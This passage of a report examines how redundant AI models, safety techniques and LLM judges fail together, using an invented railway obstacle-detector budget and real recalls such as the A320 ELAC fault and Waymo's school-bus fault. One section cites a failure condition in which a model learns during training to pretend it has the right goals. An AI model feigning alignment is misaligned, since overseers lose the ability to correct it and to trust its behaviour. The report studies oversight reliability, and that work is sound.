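Ghanem calls the claim that all three roles fail together a hypothesis, since nobody has measured it across all three. The paper cites related evidence that supports it, an experiment in which language models gave their own writing higher scores than human judges did. However, automated systems in a 2025 US government competition found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities with no human help, so automated testing is useful even if it has blind spots.

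Conventional tools can restore some independence. For instance, a program that checks every memory access uses a definition of a fault that wasn't learned from the same text as the builder's. But it finds only the faults it was written to find, and it can't check whether the specification is right. Ghanem would leave that decision to people. The paper cites the shared failures among coding agents as evidence that the specification is the weak point, although most of those failures came from a mistake in geometry (the wrong circle).

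### Safeguards on the model itself

The same problem affects the methods developers use to make an AI model behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. The combined risk from the ten is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. If even a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the combined risk is about 1%, no better than with the single safeguard.

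Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. These five show the pattern:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions, out of seven, under which it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards high ratings | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model gives the ratings, following written principles | 6 |
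| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, with a sixth unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal representations directly | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of these conditions. For example, all three may fail if a model learns early in training to pretend that it has the right goals, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A developer that used all three might believe it had three layers of protection when one problem could make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, that a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai therefore suggest more research on combining these two, though nobody yet knows whether debate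 works in practice.

The table records judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Two techniques that share a failure condition may not fail in the same cases, so the number of shared conditions can't be used as a joint failure rate. The count can still help an assessor decide which combinations to question first.

### What a second model adds to the work

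| Work | With a second detector |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis and list of obstacles | One copy serves both |
| Test recordings and labels | One set serves both |
| Training, supplier audits and records | Doubles |
| Investigating missed obstacles | Roughly doubles |
| Combiner and joint-failure analysis | New work |
| Retests after updates | Needed when either model changes |

The items in the first two rows offer the largest savings, but one mistake in either can defeat both detectors. An operator that writes two lists of obstacles and buys two sets of recordings is better protected against such mistakes but gives up most of the savings.

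Separate development also needs constant supervision, because questions about the requirements can compromise the teams' independence, as they did in Boeing's project before the 777. For the 777, Boeing wrote a single program and compiled it with three different compilers for three types of processor. This gave some protection against a faulty compiler or processor without the expense of several programming teams, but no protection against a mistake in the program.

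Later experience suggests that a better specification can reduce the number of questions. According to Bishop, each team in a NASA experiment asked 150 questions on average. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter communication rules, the average was 11. The suppliers of two obstacle detectors would also have questions, such as whether a plastic sheet counts as an obstacle. Sending every answer to both suppliers keeps the specification clear, but it also gives them the same labelling rules.

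A second version can offset some of its cost by reducing the work of testing. In "back-to-back" testing, engineers run all versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, so they don't have to work out the right answer to each test in advance. In a repeat of the experiment with teams from England, Norway and Finland, this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults. On two other sets of programs it found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, which Bishop reports was as good as the alternatives. It may have found a smaller share there partly because those researchers recorded a fault only when a majority of versions outvoted the faulty one, so they missed cases in which the majority was wrong.

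Checking only the recordings on which the two detectors disagree could make labelling much cheaper for the railway. Suppose each detector misses 100 of 100,000 recorded obstacles, and 8 of those are missed by both. The detectors then disagree on 184 obstacles, and staff can check those recordings, along with any false alarms, instead of all 100,000. This method doesn't find the 8 obstacles that both detectors miss, so it helps to improve each detector but can't measure how often they fail together.

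### An invented budget

The operator is choosing between buying detector B and spending the same money on testing detector A. The prices here are invented. Collecting and labelling a new test obstacle costs €50. Each supplier updates its model once a year. With one detector, the operator pays €100,000 a year for a retest. With two, it pays for two retests a year, which cost €110,000 each because each must check the pair as well as the updated model.

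| Extra cost of detector B over five years | € |
| --- | --- |
| Licence, adaptation and training | 800,000 |
| Separate safety assessment | 300,000 |
| Processors and combiner | 300,000 |
| Joint test on 20,000 new obstacles | 1,000,000 |
| Extra retests | 600,000 |
| Total | 3,000,000 |

The same €3 million would buy 60,000 test obstacles for detector A. The operator uses half of them to look for weaknesses and finds about 30 misses. Suppose the supplier retrains the model on similar cases and removes 80% of its misses. The operator then tests the new version on the other 30,000 obstacles.

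The table compares this with two versions of the second option, one where detector B misses 10% of the obstacles that A misses and one where it misses 40%. The last column assumes that each test produces the average number of misses for its length.

| Design | Missed obstacles per million | 95% upper limit from the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A alone, as now | 1,000 | |
| Detector A after more testing and retraining | 200 | 395 |
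| A and B, with 10% of A's misses shared | 100 | 315 |
| A and B, with 40% of A's misses shared | 400 | 720 |

Detector B is the better purchase if it would miss less than 20% of the obstacles that A misses, because in this case more testing would still leave 20% of A's misses. The operator can roughly estimate the share B would miss by running a trial version on A's known misses before signing a contract.

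The pair with 10% overlap is twice as safe as the retrained detector, but the operator can prove only a small part of the difference. Most of the money for B goes on things other than test obstacles, so the joint test is shorter, which leaves the upper limit further from the true rate.

More testing mostly finds common problems. If a cause accounts for 5% of A's misses, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 30 misses will reveal it. For a cause that accounts for 1%, the chance is only 26%. The assumption that retraining removes 80% of misses is therefore optimistic if A has many rare weaknesses. Detector B might cover some of these weaknesses even if no one has identified them.

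The budget leaves out the cost of wrong stops, which rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year on the example railway under the one-out-of-two rule. At €200 each, the extra stops cost another €1 million over five years, enough to pay for 20,000 more test obstacles.

The budget also allows very little for checking that the detectors remain separate. Each €110,000 retest includes only €10,000 for testing the pair, which covers 200 new obstacles. Even if the detectors miss none of them jointly, a test that small can show only that the joint miss rate is below 1.5%. The operator would have to rely on its old recordings. It can use them to check whether an update has brought back a known problem, but they become less informative as suppliers tune their models to them. A new joint test of 20,000 obstacles after every update would cost €10 million over five years, more than three times the whole budget. With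 detector A alone, a new test of 30,000 obstacles after each update would cost €7.5 million over the same period.

Fewer updates would reduce these costs in either case. If each supplier changed its model only once in five years, two full joint tests would cost €2 million, but the trains would run for longer with weaknesses that the suppliers already knew how to fix.

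## Monitoring the models in service

Once the trains are running, the operator can compare its two detectors on every section of track without knowing what was there. When only one signals for the brake, one of the two is wrong. The comparison doesn't reveal the obstacles that the train hits because both detectors missed them.

### What disagreement shows

A's misses are the obstacles that A alone misses plus those that both miss, and the same goes for B. Adding the two totals counts each disagreement once and each joint miss twice:

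A's miss rate + B's miss rate = disagreement rate + 2 × joint miss rate.

Suppose each of two detectors misses 0.1% of obstacles and the two disagree on 0.18%. The joint miss rate is then (0.1% + 0.1% − 0.18%)/2 = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

An operator can estimate how often two detectors miss the same obstacle from how often they disagree, but only if the operator knows each detector's miss rate from labelled cases. Detectors that disagree on 0.18% of obstacles might each miss 0.09% and never the same one, or each miss 1.09% and both miss 1%. Small errors in the miss rates also matter. At the same disagreement rate, the estimated joint miss rate is 0.01% if each detector misses 0.10% of obstacles, but 0.02% if each misses 0.11%. The method works only for yes-or-no decisions, because two estimates of a lane's position can both be wrong and still disagree.

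A fall in disagreement is therefore ambiguous:

| Per 100,000 obstacles | Now | Both suppliers improve separately | Both suppliers adopt one base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by each detector | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 108 | 40 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 6 | 40 |

In the last column, the pair misses four times as many obstacles as before, even though each supplier can truthfully report 40% fewer misses and the detectors disagree far less.

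Disagreement between models is still a good guide to where to look for errors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way to test language models on a particular application, reports a case in which a second model was tried only to save money. It disagreed with the existing model on a single item, and that disagreement exposed the first wrong translation that the checks had accepted.

A second model can also flag errors without answering the question. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one language model answer questions and scored each answer by how improbable its wording was under a second model. On general examination questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a score based on the first model's uncertainty. On some trivia questions, the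 first model's uncertainty identified errors better. All the models tested were small. A wrong answer gets a low score if the second model also assigns its wording a high probability, so this method misses shared errors too.

Agreement between answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, even when the answers all come from one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected by asking OpenAI models each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. An exploratory comparison found that OpenAI and Anthropic models also shared confident errors more often than expected by chance, though the evidence was unclear for the largest Anthropic model.

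### What to log and label

The operator's monitoring can consist of four tasks:

1. Log each channel's output before the combiner acts on it, with the input, the time, the score and the exact model version.
2. Label every disagreement and a random sample of agreements.
3. Set upper and lower alarm thresholds for the disagreement rate.
4. Measure the overlap again after every update to either model.

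Under a one-out-of-two rule, a brake record shows only that the train stopped. A detector that keeps missing obstacles could go unnoticed for years because the other one still triggers the brakes, so the log has to record the output of both detectors. The operator also needs to set a time limit after which a late detection counts as a miss. If detector A detects a tree at 800 metres and detector B detects it at 100, too late to stop, B's detection counts as a miss.

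On the example railway, with 1,000 obstacles and 10 million clear sections a year, the detectors disagree about 2,000 times a year. Fewer than two of these disagreements involve a missed obstacle, and the rest involve wrong braking. The raw disagreement rate is almost useless as a measure of missed obstacles until someone has sorted the cases.

Labelling only the cases where the models disagree gives the wrong error rates, although it would save work. Medical researchers call a similar practice discrepancy analysis, in which patients with conflicting results from two tests get a third. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, describes discrepancy analysis as typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

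To see the bias, suppose the railway also uses two language models to sort 100,000 maintenance reports a year into urgent and not urgent. Each is wrong on 2,000, including 800 that both get wrong, so they disagree on 2,400. If staff check only those 2,400 and assume the rest are right, each model appears to be wrong on 1,200 reports instead of 2,000, and the joint errors go unrecorded. If staff also checked a random 2,000 of the 97,600 agreements, they would expect to find about 16 joint errors. Finding 16 would give an estimate of about 780 joint errors a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 450 to 1,270.

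A random sample is far less useful for obstacles. At a joint miss rate of 0.01%, the railway has one joint miss in ten years, among about 100 million sections that both detectors report as clear. If staff check 10,000 of those sections each year, they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a joint miss in any one year. The operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on either detector, such as damage to trains, track inspections, or obstacles that staff deliberately place on the line.

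Without such evidence, the operator can report how often its detectors agree but not how accurate they are. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* makes the same distinction for laboratory tests that lack a reliable reference, for which its preferred terms are "positive agreement" and "negative agreement".

### Setting the alarms

An average week has about 38 disagreements. If they occur independently, nearly every week's count should fall between 20 and 57, and the operator should investigate any count outside that range. But wrong braking probably comes in clusters, for example during snow or low sun, so the operator should base its limits on its own records for each season.

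A high count may mean that a detector has deteriorated or that conditions have changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) cites findings that models disagree more on inputs that degrade their performance than on inputs like their training data. The operator also needs a lower limit, because a low count may mean that the detectors have become more alike.

Missed obstacles need a separate alarm, which will be slow to detect an increase in misses. The railway expects 1.8 obstacles a year that only one detector misses. An alarm triggered by three such misses in a quarter would go off by chance about once in 23 years. If these misses became five times as common, the alarm would have only a 39% chance of going off in the first quarter. If both detectors are confirmed to have missed the same obstacle, even once, the operator should treat that as an alarm.

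### Changes that nobody announces

The operator can check that each model running on the train's own computers is the version it tested, but an outside provider may change a model on its servers without notice. The record of which version gave which answer is also easy to lose. The students in Ding's study did not log exact versions or dates, and nobody can now recover them. Ding had to rerun one comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than a smaller model but was not more accurate.

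A provider can also withdraw a model. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 language models in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, but only 14 were still available for their final benchmark. They warn that dependence between models is not permanent and call for repeated audits as versions change.

The operator can detect many silent changes by sending the same reference inputs to each model every night. If an obstacle detector should give identical outputs each time, any difference reveals a change. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the operator has to compare how often it gives each answer. If a model used to mark 30% of 500 reference reports as urgent and now marks 40%, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

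These checks show that a model has changed, but not that it has become more like the other one. Two suppliers could move to the same base model without knowing it, and each new version could pass its supplier's own tests. The operator can require both suppliers to disclose changes of base model, but it also has to test the new pair together.

Suppose the operator has 20,000 recorded obstacles. At the rates in the earlier table, it would expect 2 joint misses from the present pair of models and 8 from a pair with a shared base model. If it investigates whenever a test produces six or more joint misses, it would detect a change to the shared-base pair about four times in five. If the pair had not changed, it would raise a false alarm in about one test in 60.

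### Pooled experience

A single model family has an advantage in service because all its users gain experience with the same model. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million demands, and the industry encounters ten million. The fault appears about ten times if everyone uses one family, but if five families share the demands equally and each has its own such fault, each fault appears about twice.

Investigators may notice that ten cases all happened in snow at night, while two may look like coincidence. A fault expected to appear twice also has a 14% chance of never appearing, and with five such faults, one in each family, there is a 52% chance that at least one stays hidden. A fault expected to appear ten times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never appearing.

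Users gain this advantage only if they report incidents to one another or to the supplier and run the same version. If the supplier releases a new model every quarter, each version encounters only 2.5 million of the ten million demands, even if everyone uses the same family. Some faults are too rare for even a large pool of experience to reveal in advance. The A330 computers, for example, failed together after aircraft with the same software had made millions of flights.

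Splitting a fleet between model families reduces the operating experience with each, but fitting two families to every train does not. If all trains carry both A and B, each model receives all ten million demands and helps to reveal the other's misses.

### When one language model checks another

Labelling takes a lot of staff time, so the railway might use a third language model to check the sample of maintenance reports. If that model makes the same mistake on 10 of the 16 joint errors, it detects only 6, and the railway underestimates how often its two models fail together.

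*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Its similarity measure is based on kappa, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives every option. If one model gives two options 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The measure averages this over all questions, then corrects for the agreement expected from models of the same accuracy.

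Nine models acted as judges, marking 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the solutions. All nine tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%.

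In a separate analysis, Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The models' errors became more similar as accuracy rose, much as Kim and colleagues found. Faulty answer keys could again explain some of this trend. The analysis used only multiple-choice questions and did not establish why the errors converge.

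*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports shared errors in forecasting as well. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from three providers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But if the errors are measured as signed differences from the outcome, much of that correlation may come from the outcomes. For example, two forecasters who work independently but say about 50% every time will have almost perfectly correlated errors.

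Later work on judges mostly supports the concern, but the size and cause of the effect are disputed. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of openly available models, and no judge marked its own answers. They compared how different judges assessed the same family's answers, so that a family with better answers would not look more biased. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. The advantage of a same-family judge ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and controlling for human opinions of the answers barely changed the estimated effect.

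Kuai and colleagues looked for pairs of models that fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain, giving more weight to easy questions. When one model judged another, its approval tended to be less reliable the more strongly the two were linked in this way, with a rank correlation of 0.51 on examination questions and 0.44 on mathematics. But without the extra weight on easy questions, the correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.03, and the reported weighting gave the highest values of the six tried.

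Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) partly rebut this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, arguing that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard for it. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. The judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of its apparent preference for its own answers, and about half the earlier results lost statistical significance.

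This test concerns self-preference, not the wider similarity effect that Goel and colleagues measured, though uncertainty could explain part of that effect too. The cause makes little difference to the railway. A judge that passes wrong answers because it cannot answer the questions itself will still miss many errors from a model that fails on the same questions.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers and found that self-preference persisted even when the answer's author was concealed. Revealing the author changed the size of this preference by only about 8%. Giving more weight to reliable judges can help. When Kuai and colleagues weighted three judges' votes by accuracy, the result was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a majority vote. Accounting for shared errors as well raised this only to 88.2%.

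A judge also needs testing on the task it will perform. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluated 21 judges and found that some moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. A judge with good average accuracy can still fail on the cases that matter most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper scoring models. On 84 cases that one scoring model got wrong with high confidence, the language models repeated its error in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of these cases may have been mislabeled.

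If the models explain their answers, a checker can look for the point where their reasoning diverges. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* and improved on majority voting by about 3 percentage points. A language model that judged whole answers did about as well as the vote. Comparing the reasoning helps only if at least one model has the right answer, so it would not reveal any of the railway's joint errors.

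People therefore still have to check some of the reports that the third model passes. In the maintenance example, a random sample of 500 of these reports would contain two or three of the 10 joint errors that the model overlooked, and the chance of finding at least one is about 94%.

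## Deciding whether to consolidate a fleet on one model family

After a few years with two detector families, the railway's managers may propose keeping family A and dropping family B. The effect depends on where B runs. If every train carries both detectors and the pair misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, removing B raises each train's miss rate to A's 1 in 1,000. If half the trains carry A and half carry B, replacing B with A makes no train less safe as long as A is as good as B, but a single fault could then stop the whole fleet. Airbus and the robotaxi company Waymo both dealt with fleet-wide faults in late 2025.

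### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM* (2025), an unofficial copy of accident records from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crew diverted to Tampa.

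The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), one of which normally controls its pitch. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the faulty unit. According to a notice from the French investigator BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably happened during a switchover between ELACs.

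Airbus found that one combination of computer and software, ELAC B with version L104, was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, according to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the computer could move the elevators far enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. Neither earlier ELAC B software nor another version of the computer, ELAC E, had this weakness. In the alert, dated 28 November, Airbus told airlines to go back to the earlier software, L103+, before the next flight. It estimated that this would take three hours of work per aircraft.

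The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* cites industry sources who put the number of affected jets at about 6,000, more than half of the 11,300 in operation. About two-thirds needed only a brief grounding, though hundreds might need new hardware and spend weeks out of service. British airlines finished their updates overnight, and operations were returning to normal by Monday 1 December, three days after the alert (Clyde & Co, *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption*, 2025). In the US, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft might need the work, at a labour cost of $255 each. The estimate excludes parts and cancelled flights.

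The cause is still uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's emergency order in July 2026, describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, Daniels (2025) guessed that the developers had added a function in L104 without protecting the data it needed against bits flipped by radiation, and Ladkin (2025) thought a hardware difference was also possible.

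The aircraft also carries spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), the dissimilar type that took over on the overheated A320 described earlier. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, explain that the SECs are more robust because they have fewer functions. They probably did nothing on the JetBlue flight. According to Checkboard (2011), in the pilots' forum thread *A320 ELAC Fault*, pitch control passes from ELAC 2 to ELAC 1, and to an SEC only if neither ELAC is available. Neither the NTSB text nor the BEA notice mentions the SECs.

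The SECs did not spare the fleet from the recall either. A standby computer protects an aircraft if its main computer stops, but Airbus's worst case was a wrong command, which could damage the aircraft before a standby took over. Regulators therefore did not accept the SECs as a reason to let airlines carry passengers. The whole fleet also shares the SECs, which have had faults of their own. The US Department of Transportation lists an order that replaced one from 2015 and required new SEC software after reports that some of the computers had stopped monitoring the elevator controls.

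The disruption was also smaller because more than 5,000 aircraft had a different ELAC version or configuration and could keep flying, and because airlines could return to an older approved version. Returning to it meant giving up the L104 update, which Airbus had designed to protect against in-flight loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

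Waymo owns and operates its cars, so it can change the software on all of them without asking anyone to visit a garage. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles for driving past stopped school buses, a fault it had already fixed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes what went wrong.

Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The obstruction rule had not caused this behaviour before the release. Testing the rule or the new prediction software alone might well have missed the fault.

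Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first case. Cars with the fault kept driving in the meantime. Police issued 12 citations, the last on 14 November, but there were no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that schools in Austin, Texas, counted 19 such incidents, five of them after Waymo sent a letter about software updates on 5 November. The staged installation may explain some of the five.

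NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and then asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The answer turned a correct decision into a dangerous one, as a radar checker could if it were allowed to cancel braking.

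### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo cars had stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then gave the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could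 cross with less hesitation.

This can happen even if every car reads the traffic lights correctly. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every five hours, for a total of 200 requests an hour, and the assistants can answer 600 an hour. In a power cut, each car requests help once an hour. The backlog then grows by 400 requests an hour, and after the first hour a new request waits 40 minutes. Splitting the cars between two model families, each with half the assistants, leaves the wait at 40 minutes unless cars using one of the families request help less often. In this example, hiring more assistants or reducing the number of requests would help more than buying a second model.

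Stanford CIS noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, and that clearing them may be difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

### Restricting a fleet instead of grounding it

One of Waymo's two further recalls in 2026 followed an event on 20 April, when an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Both generations had the same weakness, so an operator cannot count them as two families.

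The other concerned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars drove into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began resuming it 37 days later, on 25 June.

| Fault | Units covered | Immediate response | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A320 pitch computer | About 6,000 | No passenger flights until fixed | Earlier software, mostly within a weekend |
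| School buses | 3,067 | Cars kept driving | New software, finished 56 days after the first known case |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, the same day | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 |
| Freeway roadworks | 3,871 | Restrictions on freeway driving | New software, freeway driving resumed after 37 days |

Only Airbus responded by returning to an earlier version, which is an option when an update introduced the fault. Waymo's two 2026 recalls cover systems produced since March 2022, so reinstalling the previous release would presumably not have helped. Waymo instead stopped driving its cars in the conditions they handled badly, which let the rest of the service keep running.

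### The arithmetic of a mixed fleet

Suppose each model family has a 5% chance per year of a fault that grounds every train using it. A railway with one family has a 5% chance of losing its whole fleet. If the railway splits its fleet equally between two families whose faults are independent, it has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of losing the whole fleet and a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of losing at least half.

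The railway loses an average of 5% of its fleet per year with either one model family or two. With two, it loses half the fleet in 9.5% of years and all of it in 0.25%. A second family makes total losses rarer and partial losses more common, so its value depends on how many trains the railway can do without.

Suppose a fleet has 100 trains and the timetable needs either 40 or 60 of them. The table gives the share of years in which too few trains are left to run the timetable, for fleets split as evenly as possible among model families.

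| Families | Timetable needs 40 trains | Timetable needs 60 trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Four | 0.05% | 1.4% |

If the railway needs 60 trains, splitting the fleet equally between two families nearly doubles the chance of failing to run the timetable, because losing either half leaves too few trains. With an uneven split of 70 trains on A and 30 on B, the railway can run the timetable without B, but it still fails in the 5% of years when it loses A.

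In the table, two groundings in the same year count as simultaneous, which overstates the risk when groundings are short. If each lasts two weeks and starts on a random date, two groundings in the same year overlap about 8% of the time. The chance of having no trains at all then falls from 0.25% to about 0.02% per year.

The 0.25% chance of losing the whole fleet in a year assumes that the two families fail independently, which is optimistic. Suppose a fifth of each family's 5% risk comes from something they share, such as a base model or a flaw in the list of obstacles. The chance of losing the whole fleet then rises to about 1.2%. Consolidation may also lower the 5% risk, if the railway spends what it saves on certification on further testing of A and benefits from other users' experience with it. If the risk fell to 2.5%, using one family would halve the average loss.

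A railway can do better by carrying B as a reserve on every train, ready to run alone when A is withdrawn. If the two families' faults are independent, the railway loses service in 0.25% of years, whether it needs 40 trains or 60. The reserve costs about as much as running both detectors all the time, and it works only if the safety case allows B to run without A. Operators had to ground the A320 even though every aircraft has dissimilar computers, because nobody had approved passenger flights with the suspect computers out of use.

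### What the railway gives up

An operator that drops model family B loses an alternative supplier. It would have to test any new second family from the beginning, which gives the remaining supplier more leverage in the next contract negotiation.

The operator also loses the comparison with B that reveals A's errors, but it can keep most of this benefit cheaply by running B in the office on each day's recordings from all 100 trains. B can then still flag obstacles that A missed. Fitting B to 10 trains would reveal much less, since those trains meet only about 100 obstacles a year, of which A misses one every ten years. For the office checks, the trains must record data that B can use, so if B is a radar detector, they have to keep their radars.

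Staff who know B's design can question explanations from A's supplier. That knowledge fades once nobody works with B, and signing a contract with a new supplier doesn't restore it.

Markets can also drift towards commonality without anyone choosing it. Traverse and colleagues describe this in aircraft electronics, where so few component suppliers remain that two teams choosing separately would probably pick some of the same parts. Airbus therefore has its two teams agree to use different parts. A railway that wants B as a real alternative would likewise have to make sure B uses a different base model and different training data, though suppliers may prefer not to disclose these.

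### The same mistake for the same person

Consolidation also changes who suffers from a model's errors. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this problem as "algorithmic monoculture". As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the 2021 result, a shared scoring rule may look best to each organisation that uses it, yet leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

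If three banks each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three, the banks make 300 wrong rejections in total. All three reject about one person if their models err independently, but 100 people if they share one model.

Cohen and colleagues ask whether developers can avoid this with only one set of training data. They measure the probability that every model in a group is wrong about the same person. Sometimes a model is wrong because of chance in its training, such as its random starting point, and another run on the same data may get that person right. They prove that new runs help if the training method is "replicable", meaning that with a fixed random seed it usually produces the same model from different samples of data. The model then depends mostly on the seed, so each new seed gives the person a nearly independent chance of a correct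 prediction, and the probability that all the models are wrong shrinks exponentially as runs are added.

Other errors come from the data, and new training runs on the same data don't remove them. Suppose 1 qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual work history. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on such a sample may reject everyone in the group. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case more data is the only remedy, and that the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the desired protection.

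The comparison with banks only partly fits a railway. A loan applicant needs only one bank to approve the loan, whereas a person on a level crossing needs every approaching train to detect them. Suppose 10,000 people use the crossings, and each model family fails to detect a different 100 of them.

| Arrangement | People at risk |
| --- | --- |
| All trains carry A | 100, missed by every train |
| Half carry A, half carry B | 200, missed by half the trains |
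| Every train carries both and brakes if either detects someone | None |

A mixed fleet spreads the risk over twice as many people without reducing the total, which may be fairer but isn't safer.

The argument against monoculture is stronger when the railway uses models to make decisions about people, such as screening job applicants. Using two models helps if an applicant rejected by one gets a second assessment from the other. If the railway assigns each applicant to one model at random, nobody gets that second assessment.

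### Measuring before the decision

The railway should first measure the share of A's known misses that B detects. If every train carries both and B detects 90% of them, removing B makes missed obstacles ten times as common, and savings on certification are unlikely to justify that. If B detects only 10%, removing it makes missed obstacles only about 11% more common.

For a mixed fleet, the important numbers are how many trains the timetable needs and how long it takes to restore a grounded train. The railway can measure the restoration time by reinstalling an old version on a few trains. If each train takes three hours, five teams working round the clock would need 60 hours to restore 100 trains.

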